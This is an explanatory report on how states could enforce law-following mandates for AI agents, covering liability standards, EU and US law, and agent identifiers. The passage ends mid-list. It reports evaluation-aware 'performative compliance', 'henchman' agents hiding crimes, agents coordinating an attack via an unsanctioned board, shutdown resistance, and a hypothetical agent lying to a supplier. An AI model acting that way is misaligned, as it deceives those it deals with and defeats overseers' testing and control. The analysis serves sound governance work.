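# Enforcing law-following mandates against developers, deployers and unregistered AI agents

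## What a law-following mandate requires and what can be enforced

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. It may search the web, write and run software, or move money on behalf of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A law-following AI is an agent designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. A law-following mandate is a legal requirement that certain agents be designed this way. The idea in its present form comes from *Law-Following AI*, a law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025). No known statute imposed such a mandate as of December 2026. Anyone asking how a state could enforce one therefore has to work from proposals and from how related laws on AI, products and personal data are enforced.

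The case for a mandate starts from the law of agency. A human agent must obey only lawful instructions and is personally liable for unlawful acts done on a principal's orders. That doctrine assumes the agent has legal duties and something to lose. An AI agent has neither, and loyalty to its principal does not stop it from breaking the law on the principal's behalf. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want AI agents to be designed to follow the law.

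The proposal is to design agents with a general disposition to follow the law. Earlier scholars mostly assumed that statutes would have to be rewritten as computer code, but current models can read and reason about laws as legislatures write them. Rather than covering every law, the proposal gives priority to the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and it would let an agent take some legal risk. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) likewise warns that absolute compliance may be socially undesirable even if it becomes feasible. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars who met in Cambridge in August 2025 had the same worry. They discussed how automated monitoring could give rarely enforced data-protection rules a force that legislators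 never intended. A workable mandate would have to specify which laws it covers and how strictly an agent must follow them, both of which the proposal leaves open.

### Henchmen and single breaches

The authors call a loyal agent that is not law-following an "AI henchman". A henchman weighs legal consequences like any other disadvantage to its principal. It need not break the law often. The authors compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would endanger the cargo. It will avoid violations that are easy to detect and trace, and commit others when they benefit its principal.

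An agent's record is therefore a poor guide to whether it is law-following. O'Keefe and colleagues say in a footnote that they expect even law-following agents to break the law occasionally. They treat liability for those lapses as a separate question, and attach their proposed duties to developing, possessing, deploying or using a henchman. An enforcer who proves one illegal act therefore has evidence that someone breached the mandate, but has not yet proved the breach. An agent with a spotless record may still be a henchman that has not yet had a reason to break the law.

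The argument for aiming at something so much harder to prove draws on company law. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law, and directors breach their duties if they deliberately steer a company into illegality. The state cannot watch most of what a company does, so it has an interest in the company's general disposition. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) similarly distinguishes complying because of sanctions from accepting law as binding, which legal philosophers call the internal point of view. An agent that accepted law as binding would, at least in theory, comply even where nobody could be punished.

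Some experimental evidence suggests that the distinction is real. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes tests of cost-minimising agents on environmental procurement tasks, where the agents also faced managers' preferences, signals from peer agents and urgent deadlines. Naming the fine for a violation could lead agents to treat a flat legal duty as a cost-benefit calculation that favoured the violation. This henchman reasoning arose in an ordinary business setting, without anyone ordering a crime. The results also complicate a mandate, because compliance depended heavily on the agent's surroundings. The same model might count as law-following in one company's workflow and fail in another's. The tests covered a single area of regulation, and agents may behave differently in others.

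It is also unclear what it means for an AI agent to break the law, because existing law places duties on persons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) concede in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that "AIs should follow the law" is currently an empty statement, since no applicable law binds AIs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the Law-Grounding Problem. The proposed fix is to make agents "legal actors", which bear duties without necessarily having rights. Where an offence requires a mental state such as knowledge, one option is an objective test of whether the agent did the prohibited act in circumstances where a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

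Some critics at the Cambridge workshop feared that the idea would draw attention away from developers, while others thought it unfair to judge whether an agent had violated a duty without giving it procedural rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers the idea the most feasible part of the proposal. Spanish law already lets authorities sue or fine certain bodies that lack legal personality, such as investment funds, and British law supervises authorised unit trusts in a similar way.

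The dispute may matter less for enforcement than it seems to, because the sample duties below fall on people and companies, and the law needs a standard for the agent's conduct mainly to judge theirs. A legislature could supply that standard without creating a new legal category. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, would have held developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties if the model's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had a human adult done the same. However, liability under the bill depended on harmful conduct, not on whether the model was designed to follow the law.

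### Four activities and four sample duties

O'Keefe and colleagues identify four activities that a statute could regulate: developing, possessing, deploying and using an agent. Possessing an agent could mean holding its model weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour. They use "deploying" to mean making an agent available for others to use, and suggest that a statute might cover only commercial deployment. The EU AI Act instead defines a "deployer" as whoever uses an AI system under their own authority.

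For each activity the authors draft a sample duty.

| Activity | Sample duty | Standard | What an enforcer would have to prove, besides the agent not being law-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing | Take reasonable care to ensure that the agent is law-following | Reasonable care | The developer's precautions fell short |
| Possessing | Do not knowingly possess an agent that is not law-following, with exceptions | Knowledge | The holder knew, and no exception applies |
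| Deploying | Answer for the agent if it is not law-following | Strict liability | Nothing about the deployer's care or knowledge |
| Using | Do not knowingly use an agent that is not law-following | Knowledge | The user knew |

These pairings of standards and activities are illustrations, and a legislature could choose others. The choice would greatly change an enforcer's work. Under strict liability, care is no defence, so a company that offers someone else's agent to the public would be liable for flaws that only the developer could have found. It would presumably demand proof or an indemnity from the developer. A knowledge standard spares ordinary customers who cannot test an agent, but it also rewards customers who deliberately avoid asking questions. A reasonable care standard needs a benchmark of good practice for judging a developer's efforts, and there is not yet a settled way to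 build or certify a law-following agent.

Whatever the liability standard, all of these duties depend on whether the agent is law-following. Strict liability does not help an enforcer who cannot establish this.

### Enforcement before deployment and after harm

Lawyers distinguish *ex ante* rules, which someone must satisfy before acting, from *ex post* rules, which impose consequences afterwards. A law-following mandate could combine the two, as driving law does by requiring a licence and imposing liability for accidents.

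At the mild end of after-the-fact enforcement, courts might treat the use of a henchman as automatic proof of negligence, which would make the human or company behind it liable for resulting injuries. A statute might instead make developers pay for harm caused when an agent that is not law-following violates a legal duty. Or the state might impose civil sanctions even when nobody has been harmed. O'Keefe and colleagues want tools like these but doubt they are enough, and some of their reasons are stronger than others.

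One obstacle to enforcement is that illegal conduct by a deployed agent may be difficult or expensive to detect, especially as agents become better at deception. AI henchmen could have erasable memories, work across borders, and hide their crimes even from their principals, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. A victim may also know what was lost but be unable to trace the loss to a particular agent. Some defendants cannot pay. A company with few assets has little to fear from a judgment far larger than its worth, and a richer company can arrange its affairs so that the unit being sued owns very little. In the United States, immunity doctrines and indemnities also weaken lawsuits against the government and its officials.

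The immunity argument is the strongest. Few participants at the Cambridge workshop disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. They did not agree on whether it could give private companies adequate incentives. Some thought it could, through adapted forms of corporate liability or of an employer's liability for employees. Sceptics replied that once a company is insured, liability makes it more careful only if the insurer prices the risk accurately or helps to reduce it, and that cyber insurance does not seem to have improved security much.

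The alternative is to test agents before deployment. One proposal outlines an evaluation of how well an agent follows the law, with deployment permitted only if the agent reaches a minimum score. Its proponents most favor this for government roles where lawlessness would threaten life, liberty or the rule of law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress could fund government agents only if they are proven, by a specified method, to follow the law.

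Hernandez Delgado's main objection applies directly to such a test. She warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully under evaluation and differently once oversight weakens, and she cites research in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. An agent that can hide its conduct from investigators may also be able to fool an examiner, so testing before deployment does not remove the detection problem. Hernandez Delgado would add monitoring after deployment and powers to restrict an agent's capabilities, which makes testing only one part of enforcement.

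The proposal is much less firm about private companies than its name suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues see the appeal of requiring developers to satisfy a regulator before release, as drug makers must, but they worry that this would harm innovation and personal liberty, and that strict limits on possessing powerful agents could create risks of their own. They mention lighter duties, under which a developer might have to disclose which laws its agents are instructed to follow and how reliably they do so, or write and assess a plan for managing the risk. They think advance duties suit developers better than ordinary users because developers are few and can absorb the cost, but they are uncertain what to require. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan go further and decline to argue that private actors should be barred from using henchmen at all, since policing and civil suits can probably deal with much of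 the problem. They are firm only about the state's coercive powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and incarceration. A general mandate covering private agents would thus go beyond what its best-known advocates have committed to.

They also suggest supporting measures: letting the other party cancel a contract that a henchman induced, giving agents identifiers that attest to their test results, and having chips or data centres block uncertified agents.

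### What the law requires now

The US Congress has enacted very little AI legislation. A selective tracker of federal AI legislation by the law firm Steptoe (2026), dated 3 August, lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Several bills concern agents more directly, but none found so far would require agents to be designed to follow the law.

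Much of the recent activity followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that an investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed the attack to about 700 agents. More than 1,200 had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. It is unclear who would be responsible for such an attack under existing law. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes lawmakers and legal experts debating whether the main federal anti-hacking statute, consumer-protection rules or a new law should apply to the companies.

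Several of the bills would impose liability after an incident. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced legislation to make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The older AI LEAD Act, which Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) criticises, would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable when a lack of reasonable care causes harm. Under proposals like these, a developer whose agent broke into a computer system might have to pay damages or face prosecution, but none of them would make it an offence merely to supply an agent that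 would break the law if told to.

Other bills would act in advance, but they regulate properties other than law-following. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A developer can switch off a henchman as easily as a law-following agent. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted agents and make agents act like fiduciaries, that is, in their users' interests. The fiduciary requirement comes closer to a law-following mandate, because some lawyers read a fiduciary's duties as including obedience to the law, but its core is loyalty to the user, which a henchman has by definition.

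Advocates of a mandate would most like to see progress on rules for the government's own agents, and there has been a little. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, bars national security bodies from developing or using AI for unlawful surveillance, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. It is in effect, but it restricts what agencies may do with AI and does not require the AI to refuse. The Senate's draft defence bill of the same month comes nearer to regulating design. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would require the military to design and deploy autonomous weapons so that commanders keep ultimate responsibility for lethal force, which still makes a human commander the safeguard. The accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September covers internal controls, audits and board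 oversight, but it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 with its duties taking effect in stages, does not impose a general duty to make agents law-following. O'Keefe and colleagues did find the idea in a draft code of practice under the Act. The draft listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that providers of the riskiest general-purpose models would commit to consider, which falls well short of having to design it out. The laws that California and New York enacted in 2025 on frontier models, the most capable ones, centre on published safety plans and incident reports.

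These laws are still the best working comparisons for a law-following mandate. They place duties on identifiable companies before anything goes wrong, and they let public authorities demand information and impose penalties. The EU Act also divides duties between those who build a system and those who use it, and lets national authorities order products off the market. A law-following mandate would need many of the same duties and powers, but would apply them to a harder question. The state laws may not last in their present form. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

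An authority enforcing a mandate would first have to decide whether an agent's developer, deployer or user is responsible for it. It would then need a way to identify individual agents and a register linking each to a responsible party. With those in place, it could investigate a known company and try to prove that its agent is a henchman rather than a law-following agent that made a mistake. If it succeeded, it could impose a penalty, stop further supply of the agent and, if necessary, recall copies already in use. It would still have to find unregistered agents, and deal with models whose published weights anyone can download and alter and with developers abroad who may ignore its orders.

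## Dividing duties between developers, deployers and users

A commercial AI agent usually involves several companies. One trains the model, another builds and sells an agent based on it, and a third deploys the agent, which an employee then instructs. The agent's tools, such as a payment service or a search engine, may come from still other companies. When the agent breaks the law, each of these parties can plausibly blame another. Scholars call this the many-hands problem, a phrase from writing on public officials that Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in 1996.

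Dividing liability among developers, deployers and users by blame does not work well. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that each could point to the agent's autonomy to avoid liability. Copying the law of agency could make matters worse, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. A company might therefore reduce its liability by supervising its AI less.

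### Four tests for placing a duty

Kolt would instead ask how well each party could have prevented the harm, and what resources it has to put things right afterwards. The answer depends on the party's access to information such as safety-test results, its power to change the agent's design or operation, and its money and technical skill. A public authority also has to care about numbers, which is partly why O'Keefe and colleagues think advance duties suit developers better than ordinary users. That makes four tests:

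- Who can prevent the breach most cheaply?
- Who has the information to see it coming?
- Who can pay for the harm?
- How many parties would the authority have to watch?

The tests often give different answers, and a legislature need not assign every duty to one party. It can order one company to prevent a breach and another to pay for it. Under strict liability for whoever offers an agent to the public, for example, the seller pays and has to press the model company for a better model or contract. A large seller might manage that, but a small software firm that buys access to a leading model probably has little bargaining power.

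Agency law expects more of an agent with special skills, and a similar rule for AI would hold specialised agents to a higher standard of care than general-purpose ones. Kolt worries that rich developers would then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to companies with weaker safety practices and less money to pay damages.

### Applying the tests to the parts of an agent

Duties over training are the easiest to assign, because one correction to a model reaches every agent that uses it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes this argument about prohibited content, which a model company can block more reliably than many downstream developers each adding their own safeguard. The argument seems to apply equally to training a model to refuse illegal orders. The model company also holds the test results, usually has money, and has few competitors, so all four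 tests favor assigning the duty to it. But it cannot foresee every risk that arises once someone has put its model into a particular agent with particular tools.

The company that builds an agent normally writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request from a user. Adding or removing a line that tells the agent to put revenue first takes almost no effort, and the model company may never see that line. The tests of prevention and information therefore favour placing the duty on the builder. The other tests support this less, because anyone with access to a model can become a builder, and an authority would have many more companies to watch, some with hardly any assets.

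Tools and permissions determine what an agent can do in the world. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, rely heavily on these controls. They argue that because an agent reaches other companies' services through application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept only certain requests, it is constrained in ways arguably stronger than the law's discipline of human agents. This is persuasive for some breaches but not for others. An API can cap the size of a purchase order, but it cannot easily detect that the agent lied to the seller in the accompanying message.

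The business that uses the agent decides whether to connect it to a bank account and how much it may spend, so it can often prevent the breach most cheaply. The tool makers are harder to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that they are neither model providers nor system providers under the EU AI Act, even though an agent's capabilities and risks depend heavily on its tools. The Act mostly leaves their duties to contracts with the companies that build high-risk systems. The EU's AI Office may draft voluntary model terms for these contracts.

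Monitoring has to be a shared duty, because no one company sees enough. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can spot a pattern across thousands of customers, but only the business using the agent can easily check the agent's statements against the business's accounts.

Users know best what their instructions are for. But there are millions of users, most cannot test an agent, and many could not pay damages for serious harm. These facts favour giving users a narrow duty that depends on what they knew, and applying ordinary criminal law to anyone who orders an agent to commit a crime.

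### The EU AI Act's roles

The EU AI Act divides duties among three main roles, and one company can hold several of them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current definitions, which include the changes that came into force in July 2026.

A general-purpose model provider develops a model and places it on the EU market. It must give companies that build on the model the information they need to comply with the Act. Providers of the most capable models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice names four risks that these providers should examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Commercial fraud is not on the list, though harmful manipulation could overlap with it. The duties on model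 providers already apply.

A system provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Its main duties apply only if the system is "high-risk", meaning that it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or that the provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The provider must then manage risks throughout the system's life, make it accurate and robust, design it so that people can oversee and stop it, and register it. The provider usually judges its own compliance. These duties are law, but the July amendments postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

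The Act defines deployers as those who use an AI system. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and suspend its use if serious risks appear. Public bodies and some private companies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties.

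Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is "substantial" if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the amended article requires the original provider to help a company that turns its system into a high-risk one. The original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

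A law-following mandate would need a rule like Article 25 with a different trigger. A new system prompt could make a law-following agent willing to break the law for its principal without changing the agent's official purpose. If the agent is not high-risk, that change would have no consequences under Article 25. A better trigger might be any change that could make the agent more willing to break the law, including changes people make to open-weight models.

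Regulators also divide their work by role. National market surveillance authorities generally supervise high-risk systems, and the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. If one provider makes both the model and the system, the AI Office has exclusive responsibility, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). An agent that runs on another firm's model can therefore have two regulators, one supervising only the agent and the other only the model.

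### Where the EU's division leaves gaps

The most demanding duties depend on how companies classify their own systems, and the right classification is often unclear. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI had experts classify 106 uses of AI, and the experts could not firmly classify nearly 40% of them. They used a draft of the Act written more than a year before the final version, so the share may be lower now. Gardhouse and colleagues still find similar uncertainty about agents. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's staff counts as vocational training, and an agent that analyses leases might become high-risk when a dispute reaches court.

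Draft European Commission guidelines from May 2026 would settle part of how these duties are divided. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the rest of the material suggests that such uses are feasible.

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, but they may meet that duty by specifying measures for the deployer to take. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that deployers need not implement those measures. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, but it is not clear that this includes setting up complex oversight, and their duty to monitor amounts to watching the system and suspending its use. An authority could try arguing that following the instructions includes implementing the oversight measures.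 Deployers that must assess effects on fundamental rights also have to describe how they will implement oversight, which at least creates a record to check, but most businesses with an agent would have no such record.

System providers may also lack the information they need to carry out their legal duties. They have to help users interpret an agent's output and detect its failures, which is difficult without knowing how the underlying model behaves. Model providers must pass on what others need for compliance, but Gardhouse and colleagues judge the disclosure rules too general for the close supervision that agents require. As a start, they suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that the Act already generates.

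A recent amendment to the EU AI Act divides responsibility more clearly. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update*, a provider can breach the agreed text's ban by failing to take reasonable and adequate technical measures that reliably prevent such material. A deployer breaches it only by using the system for that purpose, for instance by circumventing the safeguards, so accidental generation does not count. This is close to the combination that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch, with a duty of care for developers and a knowledge standard for users. But the ban covers a narrow and recognisable kind of output, while a law-following mandate would require providers to prevent a wide range of crimes.

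### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, assign duties by developer size and concentrate on large companies that build frontier models. This approach does well on three of the four tests, since those companies are few, rich and well informed about their models. It also avoids the EU's problem of having to classify each use. But neither law imposes duties on the small firm that builds an agent on someone else's model or on the business that uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that highly capable agents from smaller organisations could escape such laws.

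Colorado splits duties between developers and deployers. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a bill that replaced the state's 2024 AI Act with a narrower law. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. An agent used to hire staff could fall under it, but one that only buys office supplies would not.

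Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to tell deployers, the businesses that use the technology, about its intended uses, known harmful uses, kinds of training data and known limitations, and how to monitor the system and review its decisions. Deployers must notify the people affected. After an adverse decision, they have 30 days to explain the technology's role and must offer human review on request "to the extent commercially reasonable". This explicit duty of human review does not depend on the developer's instructions, but the review comes after the decision.

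The Colorado law is more lenient towards companies at the start of the supply chain. A component's maker counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or otherwise intended the component for such decisions, and not if someone integrated the component without the maker's actual knowledge. A company that sells a general-purpose model may therefore have no duties. The law also stops covering the original developer when an unrelated company changes the system's intended use, and it does not impose the duty to help that Article 25 can.

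In discrimination cases, courts must divide liability between developer and deployer according to each one's fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The law voids contract terms that would shift the cost of a company's own discriminatory conduct to the other party, so a powerful developer cannot use its contracts to escape liability. It does not create any new joint liability, so if the company mostly at fault is insolvent, the victim may be unable to collect that company's share from the other.

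Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and documentation duties. Until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. That is very little for a law that covers employers, lenders, landlords and their software suppliers.

### Agents that never leave the developer's company

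Many duties begin only when a product reaches the market, which leaves a gap for agents that a developer uses only internally. The EU Act exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. The gap is smaller for finished systems, because the Act counts a system as "put into service" when a company supplies it for its own use in the EU. A company that builds a high-risk hiring agent and uses it only on its own applicants is therefore both provider and deployer.

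The gap is wider for models. A company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the market, and the own-use rule applies only to systems. A developer that reserves its strongest model for its own staff can therefore argue that it is not a provider. It could use the same argument to avoid the duty of providers to notify the AI Office when they expect a model in training to reach the systemic-risk threshold. The system built around the model might still count as put into service, but an internal coding agent would probably not be high-risk, and one built solely for scientific research may be exempt altogether.

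This gap is odd because when a company uses its own agent, the duties fall on that company under every test. It trains the model, writes the prompt, grants the permissions, monitors the results and gives the instructions.

Colorado's law handles internal use more sensibly. A company that builds a system for itself is not a "developer", since it has no customer to give the documents to, but it still has a deployer's duties towards the people it makes decisions about. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. O'Keefe and colleagues' sample duties on developing, possessing and using an agent would apply even without a release, but their duty on deploying would not, because it covers only offering an agent to others.

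### A purchasing agent that commits fraud

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to buy stock. A software firm built and sells the agent, which runs on another company's model. The retailer tells the agent to buy enough goods to meet the quarter's sales target. When a wholesaler refuses to ship on credit, the agent falsely replies that a bank has guaranteed the retailer's debts. The wholesaler ships the goods and loses its money when the retailer cannot pay.

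Current AI laws would do little for the wholesaler. Buying stock is not one of the EU Act's high-risk areas, so its oversight rules would probably not apply even after 2027. Colorado's law does not cover the sale, because the agent made no decision about a consumer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could apply only to the model company, and they focus on safety plans and incident reports. The wholesaler would have to rely on the ordinary law of fraud, contract and negligence.

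Suppose a legislature had enacted all four sample duties, and an authority could prove that the agent was not law-following. A single lie would not be enough to prove this.

| Source of the fault | Model company | Software firm | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Breaches its duty of care | Strictly liable, though careful | No breach unless it knew |
| System prompt and permissions | Probably no breach | Breaches its duty of care and is strictly liable | No breach unless it knew |
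| A manager's order to lie | Possible breach of its duty of care | Strictly liable, and possibly careless | Answers for fraud; also breaches the mandate if it knew the agent would obey |

In the training case, the model company's tests had shown that its model deceives trading partners when it risks missing a target. The company released the model without fixing the problem or warning anyone. It did not take reasonable care, but it could argue that the sample duty covers only those "developing an AI agent" and that it developed only a model. To rule out this defence, a statute would need to name model training explicitly. The software firm tested the agent properly and found nothing, but it is still liable for what it sold. Whether it can recover what it pays depends on its contract with the model company.

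In the system-prompt case, the model would normally have refused to lie, but the software firm wrote in the prompt that missing a target was unacceptable and that the model could promise whatever terms would close a deal. The software firm is mainly at fault, although an authority might ask whether a model company has taken reasonable care if one sentence can stop its model from following the law.

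The retailer may also have been careless. Perhaps the instructions recommended that an employee approve all credit terms, and the retailer skipped this step to save time. None of the sample duties covers that lapse, because the user's duty depends on knowledge. Agency law has a suitable rule, which makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, supervising or otherwise controlling their agents. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, but doubts whether the usual limit of liability to foreseeable harm suits agents that behave unpredictably. A legislature that wants businesses to use the safeguards they receive would have to add a duty of this kind.

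In the last case, a manager at the retailer orders the agent to invent the guarantee. The manager has committed fraud, but the other companies may still be liable, because a law-following agent would have refused. The authority would have to find out whether the agent's failure to refuse came from the model or from the software firm's changes. The retailer breaches the user's duty only if it knew that the agent was willing to break the law, and it could hardly deny knowing this after the agent had obeyed one such order.

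The result reverses if the manager gives the agent a well-forged guarantee and the agent, with no reason to doubt it, passes it on. The wholesaler loses the same amount and the manager is guilty of the same crime, but the agent may be entirely law-following, in which case nobody has breached the mandate.

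## Giving an agent an identity that others can check

The wholesaler in the fraud example knew which retailer it was selling to, but many victims of an agent will have only a log entry or an account name, and may not know that an AI was involved. An authority cannot ask whether the developer took reasonable care or what the user knew until it has found out which agent acted and for whom.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case set in 2030. A homeowner lets an assistant app speed up a slow internet connection. The app starts seventeen copies of Claude, which consult a service based on GPT-7 and send small open-weight Qwen agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist. One step in the chain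 traces back to "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody admits to running.

### Why software is hard to single out

An AI agent has nothing comparable to the single body that identifies a human wrongdoer from the crime to the trial. A single conversation may run on chips in several data centres. One model runs as a great many copies at once, which may share a goal or work against each other, and one task may pass between models from rival companies. Some copies exist only for the seconds a job takes, while others run for months as their operators replace the model, the instructions and the memory piece by piece, until it is unclear whether this is still the agent that made an earlier promise. Anyone copying an agent also has to decide whether to include its prompt and history along with the model's weights. Nobody can read an agent's goals from its weights, so an investigator has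 to guess from behaviour whether two copies were acting together.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might require. "Thin" identity ties each act to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity singles out the AI itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can punish or reward it directly. They illustrate the need for thick identity with twins, Betty and Anna. If Betty misbehaves and Anna always takes the blame, Betty has no reason to stop. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, punishing either alone is useless. Likewise, a sanction on an AI would have to apply to all the copies that share its goal.

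Nobody knows how to draw that boundary. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more after reading that the computer held their only copy. They take this as a sign that some models extend self-interest to their copies. The inference is weak, since a warning that it will never run again could change a model's behaviour for other reasons.

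They consider thin identity insufficient because the human may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to foresee what the agent would do. That is a good argument if the law will fine or disable agents for their own wrongs. A law-following mandate that places duties only on people and companies can probably manage without thick identity, but it does need some information that thin identity leaves out. To show that an agent is a henchman, an authority has to test it, which requires knowing which model, system prompt and tools the agent was using.

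### What an identifier could attach to

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID made up of a unique string and a set of attributes that can be looked up with it. The paper's model is an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and lets people look up its maintenance history, along with facts that hold for every 747. For an AI agent, the string could identify at least four different things.

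| Attached to | What it picks out | Use to an enforcer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One set of trained weights | Finds the model company, and faults common to many agents | Huge numbers of unrelated agents share a model |
| System | A product built on one or more models | Finds the seller | Users give the same product very different instructions |
| Instance | One user's run of the product, with its own history | Matches an incident to a particular set of logs | May last only seconds |
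| Principal | The person or company the agent acts for | Finds someone to question, sue or fine | Says nothing about how the agent works |

Chan and colleagues combine the system and instance levels of an ID in one string. If the company changes the underlying model, or a customer fine-tunes it, the system part changes. A user who reopens an old chat keeps the old ID. If an agent creates other agents, each new agent's ID links back to its parent.

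The parent link would help with swarms. Suppose a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent starts helpers at several AI companies. The telephone company records each helper's ID with each call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues say the police could often find the user by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. A user can also break the chain by pasting one agent's conversation into a new agent by hand.

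The usual alternatives to an identity that others can check are worse. An access key or login identifies an account at one service but does not link an agent's actions there to its actions at another. Internet addresses change, and several people may share one. Anyone can put another agent's name in a request.

Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that an ID's attributes include a link to the system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a list of past incidents, and the IDs of parent and child agents. They would attach the user's identity only where the stakes are high. For a law-following mandate, the system prompt would be the most useful attribute, because one line of it can greatly change how an agent behaves. But prompts can contain private information, so the ID would have to let an investigator read them without revealing them to a shop the agent deals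 with.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat linking an agent to a legal person as a separate step, which they call identity binding. Someone checks who the person or company is, then ties that identity to the agent or its actions. The result need not be public. An agent may need to be tied to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both. O'Keefe and colleagues' sample duties would add the developer and the seller to that list.

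### One purchase, step by step

Most of these proposals rely on digital signatures. A signer has two matching keys, which are in effect very large numbers, and keeps one private while publishing the other. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly this text, but not who held the key or whether the text is true.

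Suppose the retailer from the fraud example gives its purchasing agent a checkable identity. Arbel and colleagues describe the basic scheme, and Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, works out a stricter version in which a checkpoint sits between the agent and every tool it uses. Combining them, a purchase might go like this:

1. The retailer obtains a pair of keys, and a body that the wholesaler trusts confirms that the public key belongs to the retailer.
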